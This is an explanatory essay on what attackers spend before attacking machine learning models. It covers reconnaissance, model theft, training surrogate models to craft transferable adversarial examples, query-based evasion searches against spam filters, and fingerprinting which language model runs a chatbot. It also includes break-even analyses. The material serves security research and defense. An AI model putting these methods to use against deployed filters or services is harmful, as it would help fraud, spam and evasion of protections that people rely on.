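# What an attacker spends before attacking a machine learning model

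## What does an attacker pay for before attacking a model?

Some people profit when machine learning models that sort email, screen card payments or look for malicious software make mistakes. The field of adversarial machine learning studies how they cause those mistakes. Many of these attacks take preparation. An attacker may have to learn how the target works, obtain or imitate it, collect data, rent computers and pay people with the right skills. Much of this spending comes before the first attempt and makes up the attacker's initial costs. These costs matter to the defender too, because an attacker who expects to earn less than the preparation costs has little reason to begin.

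### The target and the attack

A spam filter is a good example. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on spam filters by 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025). To build a filter, a developer gathers past emails labeled as spam or legitimate and runs a training program on them. The program adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's output matches the labels as often as possible. The trained model consists of the weights and the code that applies them, which fit in a file that someone can copy.

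Once in use, the model turns each new email into a score. According to the vulnerability database AVID (2023), the security company Proofpoint's filter gave each word in an email a number and treated the message as spam if the total was too low. Filters for card fraud work the same way with other inputs. The payment company Stripe's filter weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, an account by a Stripe engineer.

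A query is one input sent to the model and the model's answer. Someone attacking a spam filter can query it by sending a test email to a mailbox they control. The answer may be a numerical score, or only whether the message arrived. Some companies sell queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model theft, explains that training is expensive because it takes large datasets, expert knowledge and computing power, so customers pay per query to use a model that its owner keeps secret.

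An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives two examples: a spam message that passes the filter and a fraudulent card payment that the screening model classes as genuine. Changes to an image can be too slight for a person to see. A spammer has a different constraint, because the altered email must still make sense to its reader and carry the offer.

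How hard it is to find such an alteration depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which change to an email will move the score most. The attacker does this on their own machine, where the defender will find it hard to detect, says the American non-profit MITRE in *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and must search by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but every query passes through a system the defender may be watching. MITRE says in *Black-Box Optimization* that these attacks are generally less effective than white-box ones but require much less access. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such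 as the model's general design but not its weights.

White-box knowledge is therefore worth money, but it can also be expensive. Raff and colleagues class some attacks as impractical because of the information they require. An attacker can instead train or acquire a surrogate model to stand in for the target, use full knowledge of the surrogate's weights to prepare adversarial examples, and then try them on the target. The examples often work there too, an effect researchers call transfer. Surrogates are also called substitutes, proxies and knockoffs, among other names.

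### Initial costs, ongoing costs and rewards

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) point out in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* that most research on these attacks ignores their cost. They propose a simple model of the attacker's costs and rewards, and use it in a mathematical game between attacker and defender. Initial costs do not depend on the number of attacks. Ongoing costs grow with every attempt, and consist mainly of the computation needed to alter each input, plus any fee the model's provider charges per prediction. Rewards also grow with the number of attempts, but they can be negative, since the defender may learn something about the attacker's methods from a failed attempt.

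Samsinger and colleagues list six initial costs. The table shows how each applies to the spam filter and when an attacker can avoid it.

| Initial cost | What it means for a spam filter | When the attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on the victim | Finding out which filter the victim uses and what its answers reveal | Seldom entirely, though published documentation makes it cheaper |
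| Theft of the model | Breaking into a network and copying the model file | When the file is public, or a surrogate is good enough |
| Data for a surrogate | Collecting spam and legitimate emails like those the filter handles | When the attacker has the model file or finds a suitable ready-made model |
| Computation to train the surrogate | Running the training program, perhaps several times | In the same cases |
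| Hardware and software | Computers, mail servers, attack tools | In part, through free tools and free computing accounts |
| Human capital | People who can do all of this | Never entirely, although research papers seldom count it |

Some of these costs arise even if no attack takes place. Samsinger and colleagues note that anyone considering an attack on a model already spends time investigating the options, learning about the target or building a prototype. Their game goes further and charges the full initial cost to an attacker who decides not to attack, on the assumption that one has to set up an attack before judging how good it is. They acknowledge that this assumption is open to discussion. For example, a spammer who studies a filter for a week and then loses interest has spent the week but never paid for a surrogate.

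The week of study is a sunk cost because the attacker has already spent it. The surrogate is still an avoidable cost. The difference is timing, not the kind of expense, so the price of a training run is avoidable before the run and sunk afterward. Only avoidable costs can count against going ahead, because the sunk ones are gone whatever the attacker decides. A few purchases fall in between, such as a graphics card, which a spammer who gives up can resell, unlike hours on a rented one.

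### Several routes to one attack

Several of the six items can replace one another, so the price of an attack is not the sum of all six. The case records in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) show attackers choosing between these alternatives.

In one recorded exercise, a red team (specialists who attack a system to test it) used a valid account to enter a network, found the target's model file and training data, and copied both out. The team prepared adversarial examples offline on the stolen model, checked them against the live service, and succeeded. It didn't have to collect data or train a surrogate model, so its effort went into reconnaissance and the theft.

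The attack on Proofpoint's spam filter required queries and a training run, but no break-in. Researchers discovered that the product left its model's scores in email headers, the technical lines that travel with each message, and collected those scores by sending many emails through the system. According to the official vulnerability notice, quoted in Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an attacker could build a copycat model from the scores and use it to write emails that the filter would rate favourably.

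Other attackers combine these resources differently. A team that tested a commercial face identification service trained its surrogate on open data and used queries to learn which people the model could recognise. Researchers who studied a Kaspersky antimalware product collected their own malicious and clean files and labelled them with the product's verdicts. MITRE also lists using an off-the-shelf model as a surrogate, which would avoid training one, but it rates this method as feasible and the other two ways of getting a surrogate as demonstrated. Sometimes an attacker can get the model file itself for next to nothing, as one group of researchers did by downloading apps from the Google Play store and extracting the models inside.

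Some real attackers skip nearly everything on this list. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The study covered only one product and only samples the detector was already unsure about, so it may have missed more elaborate attacks.

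An attacker's initial cost is thus the cost of the cheapest route that works well enough for the purpose. The 2021 game by Samsinger and colleagues ignores this choice and assumes one constant initial cost, as if every attack required the same intelligence, surrogate and equipment. That keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the difference in cost between stealing a spam filter and imitating it.

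Even an attacker who has the model file may need more information, because a model rarely works alone. Proofpoint told the researchers that they had modelled an interim score, which the product does not use directly to block spam, and that most customers run a second detection engine beside the first. If that is right, an attacker with a perfect copy of the model would still have had to find out how the rest of the system behaves.

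### Costs that are hard to place

Query fees can be an initial or an ongoing cost, depending on what the queries are for. Suppose, with invented prices, that a provider charges one dollar per thousand queries. An attacker who needs 50,000 queries to build a copy of the model pays an initial cost of $50, whether they then send ten altered emails or a million. An attacker who builds no copy and instead spends 500 queries on perfecting each email has an ongoing cost of 50 cents per email for as long as the campaign lasts. Samsinger and colleagues have this second use in mind when they class the provider's fee as an ongoing cost. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* gives avoiding per-query fees as a motive for copying a model, which means paying more at the start to pay less later.

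Test queries also count as preparation when they show whether the method works at all, but testing each email before sending it adds to the cost of every attempt. Both the red team and the Kaspersky researchers tried their adversarial examples on the real target before counting the attack as a success.

A surrogate is more difficult because the target keeps changing. Proofpoint said in its reply that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that its newer engine adjusts its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which would defeat an attacker who collects scores in bulk and trains a copy afterwards. Proofpoint is defending its own product, and in the same document it concedes that the problem affected all versions of Proofpoint Email Protection, though it rates the severity as low. Frequent change is common elsewhere too. Stripe reports that it can train its fraud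 model in less than two hours, and it promised new models daily in an older announcement, in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*.

An attacker who has to rebuild the surrogate whenever the target changes pays a recurring cost. This cost grows with the number of changes to the target, not the number of emails sent, so it fits neither of the two categories from 2021. Within the life of one version of the filter, it behaves like an initial cost with a deadline. If a surrogate stays useful for a week, the spammer has a week to earn back what it cost.

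How often an attacker has to pay for a new surrogate is much less certain than the vendors' update schedules suggest. Surrogates work because attacks can transfer between models that are not identical, so an old one may well remain useful after a modest update to the filter. Neither Proofpoint nor Stripe reports how quickly a copy of its model loses its value. The second surrogate should also cost less than the first, because the attacker keeps the code, the experience and most of the collected emails, and pays again mainly for fresh scores and another training run.

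## When do initial costs change the decision to attack?

An initial cost can deter an attacker only if the attacker can still avoid it and expects too few attempts to earn it back. In the game that Samsinger and colleagues published in 2021, the attacker always pays the initial cost, so neither condition can be modeled. The game is still the best starting point because it shows how to value a single attempt.

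### What one attempt is worth

The game has two players, who choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice. The defender picks a model to classify a batch of inputs, such as a month's emails. The attacker controls some of those inputs, and either alters them with one of several attack methods or leaves them alone. Samsinger and colleagues write each player's result as

utility = −I − O + TR

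where I is the initial cost, O the ongoing cost and TR the total reward. The attacker's ongoing cost and reward both grow with the number of attempts, so they combine into an expected payoff per attempt, E. Let O now stand for the cost of one attempt, R₊ for the gain from a success, R₋ for the loss from a failure, and ASR for the attack success rate. Then

E = −O − R₋ × (1 − ASR) + R₊ × ASR

In a made-up example, a spammer spends $0.50 to alter and send each email, and 40% of the altered emails get through. Each success earns $10, and each failure costs $1 because it wears out a sending account. The expected payoff per email is $4.00 − $0.60 − $0.50, or $2.90.

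An attempt is worth making if E is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain the success rate gives E = (R₊ + R₋) × ASR − (O + R₋), which is positive whenever

ASR > μ, where μ = (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

For the spammer, μ is 1.50 / 11, or about 0.136, so sending altered emails pays if more than about 14 in 100 get through. One line of the published derivation has a minus sign in front of the success rate instead of a plus, but the final rule is correct.

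Samsinger and colleagues expect the real threshold to be much lower. They argue that attackers seldom lose anything when an attack fails, because most crimes of this type go unpunished, and that the reward far exceeds the cost of the computation. That puts μ close to zero, and they conclude that a rational attacker will always attack if there is even a slight chance of success. This is a judgment about typical attackers. They did not measure the rewards or penalties, and they chose μ arbitrarily in their illustrations.

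Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that if attacks cost nothing, every target would be under attack all the time, and people would ask why there is so little spam instead of why there is so much. Herley's condition for a profitable attack counts every cost, including those of setting up, finding suitable victims and turning access into money, whereas the 2021 rule counts only the costs of each attempt.

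### Why the initial cost drops out

Suppose the attacker can make N attempts. In the 2021 game, attacking yields −I + N × E and refraining yields −I. The difference is N × E, which doesn't include the initial cost I, so by this rule the spammer should attack whether the preparation cost $20 or $20 million. This result depends on the game's assumptions that the initial cost is the same for every attack method and that an attacker who refrains also pays it.

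Huang and Wu (2025), in *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker*, apply the formula from 2021 to watermarks, hidden signals that let the owner of a model prove that a copy is theirs. The defender decides how strongly to mark the model, and the attacker decides how hard to attack it. The initial cost again does not depend on what either player does, so it cancels when a player compares options. Huang and Wu therefore find that neither side's best choice depends on the initial costs. This result follows from the set-up and is not evidence that real attackers ignore what preparation costs.

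The 2021 rule is right for a spammer who already has a working surrogate, because the initial cost is sunk and only E matters. Someone still deciding whether to build the surrogate needs a rule that also counts the initial cost.

### The break-even volume

An attacker who has spent nothing yet gets zero by staying out, instead of −I. Attacking is profitable only if N × E is greater than I, so the attacker needs more than I / E attempts, the break-even volume. If the spammer's preparation costs $20,000, again an invented figure, the break-even volume is 20,000 / 2.90, or about 6,897 emails.

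The initial cost also raises the success rate the attacker needs. Since E equals (R₊ + R₋) × (ASR − μ), the condition for entering becomes

ASR > μ + I / (N × (R₊ + R₋))

The added term shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The table shows its effect on the spammer.

| Emails the spammer can send | Result of entering, with the $20,000 still unspent | Gain from attacking, with the $20,000 already spent | Success rate needed to enter |
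|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −$17,100 | $2,900 | Impossible (above 100%) |
| 5,000 | −$5,500 | $14,500 | 50% |
| 6,897 | About $0 | About $20,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | $9,000 | $29,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | $270,000 | $290,000 | 15% |

A spammer who knows these figures and has 5,000 emails to send will not start. But one who has already paid the $20,000, perhaps expecting a larger campaign, gains $14,500 by going ahead, which reduces the overall loss from $20,000 to $5,500. With 100,000 emails, the initial cost hardly matters, and the success rate needed is close to the 14% of the original rule.

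The number of attempts therefore matters to the attacker, whereas in the 2021 game it affects only the defender. Hardening a model against adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Samsinger and colleagues use a published case in which accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculate that the hardened model is the better choice only if more than about 17% of all inputs are adversarial. They say that an attacker may control as little as 1% in practice, so many defenders should leave their models as they are, even though the attacker will always attack.

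An initial cost that an attacker can avoid by not attacking can deter one who controls only a small share of a model's inputs. Suppose a spam filter handles 500,000 emails before an update makes the spammer's surrogate model useless, and the spammer controls 1% of them. That leaves 5,000 attempts, too few to justify spending $20,000 on preparation. So when the attacker's share of inputs is too small to justify a defense, it may also be too small to justify an attack. This protection is weaker if many organizations use the same filter, because the spammer can spread the initial cost over attempts against all of them.

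*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) calculates the break-even point for a real project, though one that targeted people rather than models. The researchers built a tool that gathers information about a person online and writes them a tailored phishing email. They estimated that building it took 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at $62 an hour, the average wage of a machine learning engineer. In their trial, about 54% of recipients of the fully automated emails clicked on the link. They valued each successful fraud at $136, an industry estimate. Each email cost five cents, plus a minute of labor at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

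The paper had no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so it uses three conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 7.9%, 2.35% and 0.6%. Combined with the paper's other figures, these rates imply a profit of about $5.64, $1.58 or $0.30 per email. The paper reports break-even volumes of 2,859, 10,213 and 54,123 people, a nineteenfold range that comes from varying the least certain input.

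The initial cost in that calculation is also uncertain. The paper values the builder's time at an American engineer's wage and the operator's at an average Russian wage. If the builder earned the operator's wage, the tool would cost about $1,400 and every break-even volume would be eleven times smaller. An engineer would probably not work for that, so the cost for a low-wage attacker lies somewhere between $1,400 and $16,120. The paper calls the $16,120 a sunk cost, but it belongs in a break-even calculation because anyone deciding whether to build such a tool can still avoid it.

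### When a cheaper method will do

Most attackers can choose among several methods, and those that cost more to set up often have a higher success rate. Suppose the spammer could also use simple tricks, such as misspelling suspicious words, instead of using a surrogate. This costs $2,000 to set up and gets 20% of emails through, so each email earns an average of $0.70. These figures are also invented.

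The simple tricks break even at about 2,860 emails. The surrogate becomes more profitable than the tricks only above about 8,180 emails, when the extra $2.20 it earns per email covers its extra $18,000 of preparation. Between those volumes, the spammer should attack with the simple tricks. With 5,000 emails, for instance, they earn $1,500, while the surrogate would lose $5,500. A high initial cost can therefore rule out one kind of attack without preventing others.

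*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this choice in cybersecurity. An attacker can add AI to conventional methods. This brings a running cost that rises with how intensively the attacker uses AI, and a fixed cost F if they use any at all. An attacker who uses no AI avoids F and still breaks into some systems. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the expected gain from additional break-ins, minus the running cost, is greater than F. Once the attacker has adopted AI, F doesn't affect how much of it they use.

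In Bono's model, a defender's spending on AI can lead an attacker to adopt it too. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and the defender's AI less effective, so it is worth more when the defender has more AI. According to the model, when F (the fixed cost of adopting AI) was high, attackers used conventional methods until defenders had invested beyond a threshold. Bono takes F to be roughly zero today, citing open-source models, AI services and ready-made attack tools. If so, the fixed cost no longer deters attackers from using AI. But Bono does not measure F, and a general cost of adopting AI would not include the cost of studying a particular target or building a surrogate for it.

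Paying more at the start can also make each later attempt cheaper. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates the cost of manipulating a crowdsourced fact-checking system, in which users vote on notes, by adding the costs of training a model, acquiring accounts and casting votes. The paper acknowledges that these phases may not be independent, because a better model could place the accounts more precisely and so reduce the number of votes needed. Maintaining the accounts costs orders of magnitude more than either training the model or voting, so an attacker would have reason to spend more on the model if that reduced the number of accounts needed.

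### Preparing without attacking

Attackers usually prepare in stages, and they can learn in an early stage whether the later ones are worthwhile. An attacker who studies a target and then leaves it alone may therefore have made a reasonable decision.

Suppose the spammer's $20,000 consists of $5,000 for reconnaissance, which has to come first, and $15,000 for building the surrogate and the rest of the attack. The spammer can send 10,000 emails. Reconnaissance reveals whether the filter is weak, letting 40% of altered emails through, or strong, letting only 5% through. Against a weak filter, the emails earn $29,000, which leaves $14,000 after the remaining $15,000 is spent. Against a strong filter, each email loses an average of $0.95, so the spammer abandons the attack, which would lose money even if the remaining work were free.

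Before the reconnaissance, the spammer knows only the probability p that the filter is weak. Reconnaissance costs $5,000 and has an expected gain of p × $14,000 before that cost, so it is profitable on average if p is greater than 5/14, or about 36%. If p is 40%, ten investigations lead on average to four campaigns that earn $9,000 each after all costs and six abandoned investigations that lose $5,000 each, for a total profit of $6,000, or $600 per target.

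The spammer profits only because reconnaissance shows which filters are weak. If the spammer skipped it and built an attack for every target, learning whether the filter was weak only after sending a few emails, the average result would be 0.4 × $29,000 − $15,000, a loss of $3,400 per target. Reconnaissance saves the $15,000 spent building an attack on six targets out of ten. The 2021 assumption that an attacker must set up an attack in order to judge it applies to attackers who have no cheaper way to find out.

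This advantage can disappear if the reconnaissance is sometimes wrong. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of weak filters as strong and 10% of strong filters as weak. The spammer then skips some profitable targets and pays to build attacks against some hopeless ones. The average profit of $600 per target becomes a loss of $860, so the spammer should not investigate.

Herley treats the choice of victims in a large population as the same problem. An attacker has to guess who will fall for the attack and yield enough money, using only outward signs such as a person's occupation or address. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks, the signs must be 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Herley cites a study of mammograms, a test improved over decades, in which a positive result was about 14.5 times as common among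 women with cancer as among women without it. An attacker who cannot tell targets apart well enough may lose all the gains from good targets on bad ones. Herley assumes that collecting the signs costs little compared with the attack, which will often be untrue when a model's owner keeps its workings secret.

Defenders can make reconnaissance less reliable with honeypots, which are decoy computers that waste an intruder's effort or record their methods. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes a game by Kiekintveld and colleagues in which the attacker can probe possible targets before choosing whether to attack, but each probe may give a false answer. In the game in *Deception by Design* (2015), an attacker who cannot recognize honeypots withdraws altogether when about half of the systems are decoys, while an attacker with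 some ability to recognize them keeps attacking.

Being able to recognize decoys always benefits the attacker in that game, but it can also benefit the defender. When roughly 60% to 70% of the systems are real, the defender does better against an attacker who can sometimes spot a decoy. Such an attacker no longer attacks everything, and in some cases withdraws.

Real people may not make these calculations. *Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which people played attackers in a game with honeypots. Probing the network was free for some, had a constant price for others, and became steadily more expensive for the rest. Their decisions to attack were much the same in all three conditions. This partly fits the theory, because players who have already paid for a probe should ignore its price when deciding whether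 to attack. But a higher price should also lead players to probe less and so to decide with less information. The experiment is weak evidence about criminals, who risk their own money and can choose other work.

Some attackers do not want money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) lists curiosity, ideology, espionage and national security among the motives for attacks on computers. The break-even rule still works for such attackers if R₊ stands for whatever they value, but outsiders cannot measure that value. A government may be willing to spend $20,000 on preparation to get a single file past one malware detector.

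### Fixed costs in ordinary cybercrime

Researchers have studied fixed costs in ordinary cybercrime for longer than in attacks on machine learning, and they have data on what cybercriminals do. Herley argues that cybercrime becomes a lasting problem for the general public only when attackers can spread their one-time costs over many attacks. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to its cost, as with a standard phishing email. Attacks that require researching each victim are not scalable. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that attackers who spend effort on each victim reach far fewer people and have to make up for it by finding victims of above-average value.

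Adversarial examples may or may not be scalable. An alteration that works on every email, such as a block of harmless text that makes the filter more likely to accept the email, is scalable once the attacker has found it. If each email needs its own search, the ongoing cost grows with every message. Both approaches may require the same surrogate, but the attacker recovers the initial cost sooner with the reusable alteration because O is smaller.

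Preparation is worth no more than the rewards of the attack, which are often modest. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. Stolen passwords are also hard to turn into money, because banks can reverse most transfers. A criminal therefore needs accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

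Carlini and colleagues use a fixed cost to explain why criminals leave some software alone. In their simple model, the value of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the code. They say a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so little-used programs are poor targets even when their security is bad. They argue that language models would change this by making simple flaws much cheaper to find, so that attacks on programs with few users could become profitable. A machine learning model that only one small company uses may have had the same kind of protection, and could lose it in the same way.

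The best measurements come from Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They wanted to explain why criminals who attack large numbers of computers use so few of the known flaws. Earlier work had found attacks on about 100 out of 50,000 reported vulnerabilities. In their model, developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, and keeping an old one working costs almost nothing. The old exploit earns less over time as people install updates. The attacker puts off developing a new one as long as

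C / (r × N) > (δ / (λ + δ)) × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per computer, N is the number of computers, and Δθ is the additional share of computers that the new exploit would open up. λ is the rate at which people install updates, and δ is how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. If the new exploit works only on computers that the old one already reaches, Δθ is zero, and any cost is a reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that attackers would use one exploit per version of a program and keep it for a long time.

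They tested this on records from more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. The data, compiled in July 2013, covered up to three years of attacks per computer and contained 2.3 million observations, each describing two successive attacks and the time between them. In all four categories of software, the most common pattern was a repeat of the same attack. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after about 800 days. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), had also found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it.

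If attackers need enough victims to cover the cost of an exploit, a cheaper exploit should have a lower break-even volume. Allodi and colleagues could not see what attackers spent, so they used a standard rating of how complex each vulnerability is to exploit. When the later attack used a vulnerability rated low in complexity, it reached 20% to 38% fewer computers, depending on the statistical method. Their model predicts such a decrease, but a complexity rating is only a rough substitute for cost, and the ordinary regressions explained at most 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked.

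Such slow change could have explanations other than fixed costs. Allodi and colleagues consider whether the delays reflect a shortage of people who can write working exploits, but think this unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Attackers may also have trouble finding reliable suppliers for the parts of an attack they do not make themselves. The data cannot rule out either explanation, and cover only attacks that Symantec's software detected.

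The clearest support for the role of development effort comes from an apparent exception. Attackers used two different exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts will almost never happen. Allodi and colleagues compared the exploits' published code and found that one was essentially a rearranged copy of the other with different variable names. The second exploit had taken almost no work to make, so attackers had no reason to wait until the first stopped working. When the researchers removed this pair from the data, the predicted pattern returned.

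## What does it cost to find out about the target?

The $5,000 that the spammer spent on reconnaissance in the earlier example was invented, and real prices vary widely. Identifying the language model behind a chatbot can cost less than a cent. A spammer on a social network, however, may need many failed attempts to learn why the network blocks their posts.

### What an attacker needs to know

The attacker first has to know that the target uses a model. Drawing on earlier work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, list three more things to know: the data the model learned from, the features it uses (such as the words in an email) and the learning algorithm. They add that this list covers only the model, which is one part of a larger system. In some products that watch for network intrusions, traffic that matches a known attack takes a separate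 path and never reaches a model.

MITRE calls this information gathering reconnaissance and sorts it by where the attacker looks. Research papers, preprints and company blogs may describe the model's design. Many organizations train a publicly known design on private data, so the design's name alone helps an attacker build a surrogate. Published security research shows which attacks work on that class of model and sometimes includes the code. The target's websites may give technical details of its products and the names and roles of its staff, and app stores show which apps contain AI components. The attacker contacts the target's systems only in active scanning, for instance by checking which services its network exposes or by emailing a service address to see whether an AI agent replies.

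Searching public sources mostly takes time, and MITRE does not estimate how much. Owners often shorten the search by publishing details of their systems, as Stripe's engineer did by describing the company's fraud filter. They also expose information by mistake. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers found source code and security credentials of the facial recognition company Clearview AI on a misconfigured server. Using a public source can still leave a trace, because the target may host the file on its own server and can then see who downloaded it.

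### Searching for a cheap evasion

An attacker can seldom read in a document which words would get a particular email past a filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries it takes to find out. Their attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send any other email to see the verdict. The attacker also has an ideal email, the one with the best sales pitch, and loses something with every change to it:

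cost(x) = Σ cᵢ × |xᵢ − bᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered email, bᵢ is its value in the ideal email, and cᵢ is the damage from changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would do more damage than removing most other words. The attacker wants an email that the filter accepts and that has the least total damage, or close to the least. The number of queries must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of features, for example with its square, because a search that doubled with every added feature would soon become impossible. The attacker only has to learn enough about the filter to find such an email.

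Lowd and Meek proved results for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the email if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose first that the features are continuous. The attacker changes the blocked email into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must affect the verdict. The attacker then adjusts that feature in ever smaller steps until the email is right at the threshold. From there, the attacker varies each of the other features until the verdict changes, and so learns its weight relative to the first. The best evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of damage. With a polynomial number of queries, this method finds an evasion whose damage is as close to the minimum as the attacker likes.

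Features that are either present or absent, like words, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The attacker can still find a good evasion if every changed word does the same damage to the email they ideally want to send. The search starts with the list of changes that turn this ideal email into one the filter accepts. It drops any unnecessary change, then tries to replace two changes with one, and stops when no such step leaves an acceptable email. The result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some other acceptable email needed fewer than half as many, one of its changes would do more to get the email accepted than two of the current ones, and the search would have found that swap.

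An attacker can reuse weights learned from continuous features to help disguise any later email, but must repeat the search over words for each new sales pitch.

Lowd and Meek tested the search over words on two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, which they trained on 500,000 hand-labeled Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker knew only a list of English words, either 23,000 from a dictionary or 1,000 of the most common, and ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

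| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the disguised emails were within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The shorter list cut the median number of queries at least tenfold but required changing a few more words in each email. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that mattered, which were 16.3% of attempts on naive Bayes and 27.6% on maximum entropy.

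At one test email per second, 25,000 queries would take about seven hours and 261,000 about three days. Proofpoint updates every five minutes, so its rules would have changed many times by then. Lowd and Meek do not settle how well their method works against a changing filter. They designed it to be easy to analyze, though, and say that an attacker who knows spam well could succeed with far fewer queries.

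### Which language model is behind a service?

Many chatbots run on a language model that another company built. An attacker who knows which model it is can look up its known weaknesses, or prepare the attack on the same model elsewhere. Attackers can identify the model from its answers, which researchers call fingerprinting. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced the first fingerprinting method for applications built on language models. The method sends a few carefully chosen queries and gives the answers to a trained classifier. According to *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), it needed eight queries to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy.

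Newer methods differ mainly in the questions they ask. Parikh asks everyday questions such as "Name a poet" and checks the one-word answers against how often each known model gives them. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requests 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single answer, because each model has its own pattern of picking numbers. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) trained a program to choose the three most revealing questions from a pool of 50. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) uses questions written to suit the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant, and then asks a follow-up about the answer.

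| Method | Possible models | Queries to the target | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 93.9% |
| Meng and colleagues | 51 | 1 | 92.7% |
| Meng and colleagues | 51 | 4 | 97.1% |
| Parikh | 94 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Parikh | 94 | 40 | 92.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 27 | 6 | 80.6% |

Finding out about the target costs very little money. Parikh paid $7.20 for 36,918 queries when using the method to check whether companies that host open models serve the ones they advertise. At that average price, forty questions cost less than one cent. The attacker also needs reference answers from every candidate model. Parikh's panel needed about 72,000, which would cost around $14 at the same price, and more if the candidates are expensive commercial models. The attacker can spread this initial cost over every service they investigate. Li and colleagues estimate that their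 method costs about 4.4 cents per target, including the queries to the candidates.

The lowest accuracy in the table for a full set of questions, 36.6%, may be the most realistic. Li and colleagues obtained it by testing *LLMmap* on services with 18 different system prompts, the hidden instructions with which an operator adapts a model to a task, while its reference answers came from a general prompt. Even a one-sentence system prompt lowered Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Modified models are also hard to identify. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), the eight *LLMmap* queries led to the right parent model for only 5 of 22 suspect models. When Kurian and colleagues had a second model reword the answers, *LLMmap* recognized between 5% and 45% of the original models, down from at least 90%.

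Some easily collected signals also work less well on new data than in development. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognize related models by how many tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) a service counts in a prompt. The test was perfect on the development data but caught only half of the related pairs in new data. Checking whether a service runs a particular suspected model is easier. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports an error rate below 11% for this check, using about a hundred queries that each ask for a single token.

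An attacker who knows the model's name still has much to discover, including the system prompt and any filters around the model. Queries can reveal more, including some of the model's internal dimensions, but learning these is already a step toward copying it.

### Exposed and hidden systems

All these methods assume that the attacker can choose an input and see the model's output, as with a public chatbot. Apruzzese and colleagues call systems that do not allow this "invisible", such as a tool that monitors a company's network. The people it monitors may not know that it has reacted, or when or why. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a commercial detector of phishing pages. To find out how it classified their page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

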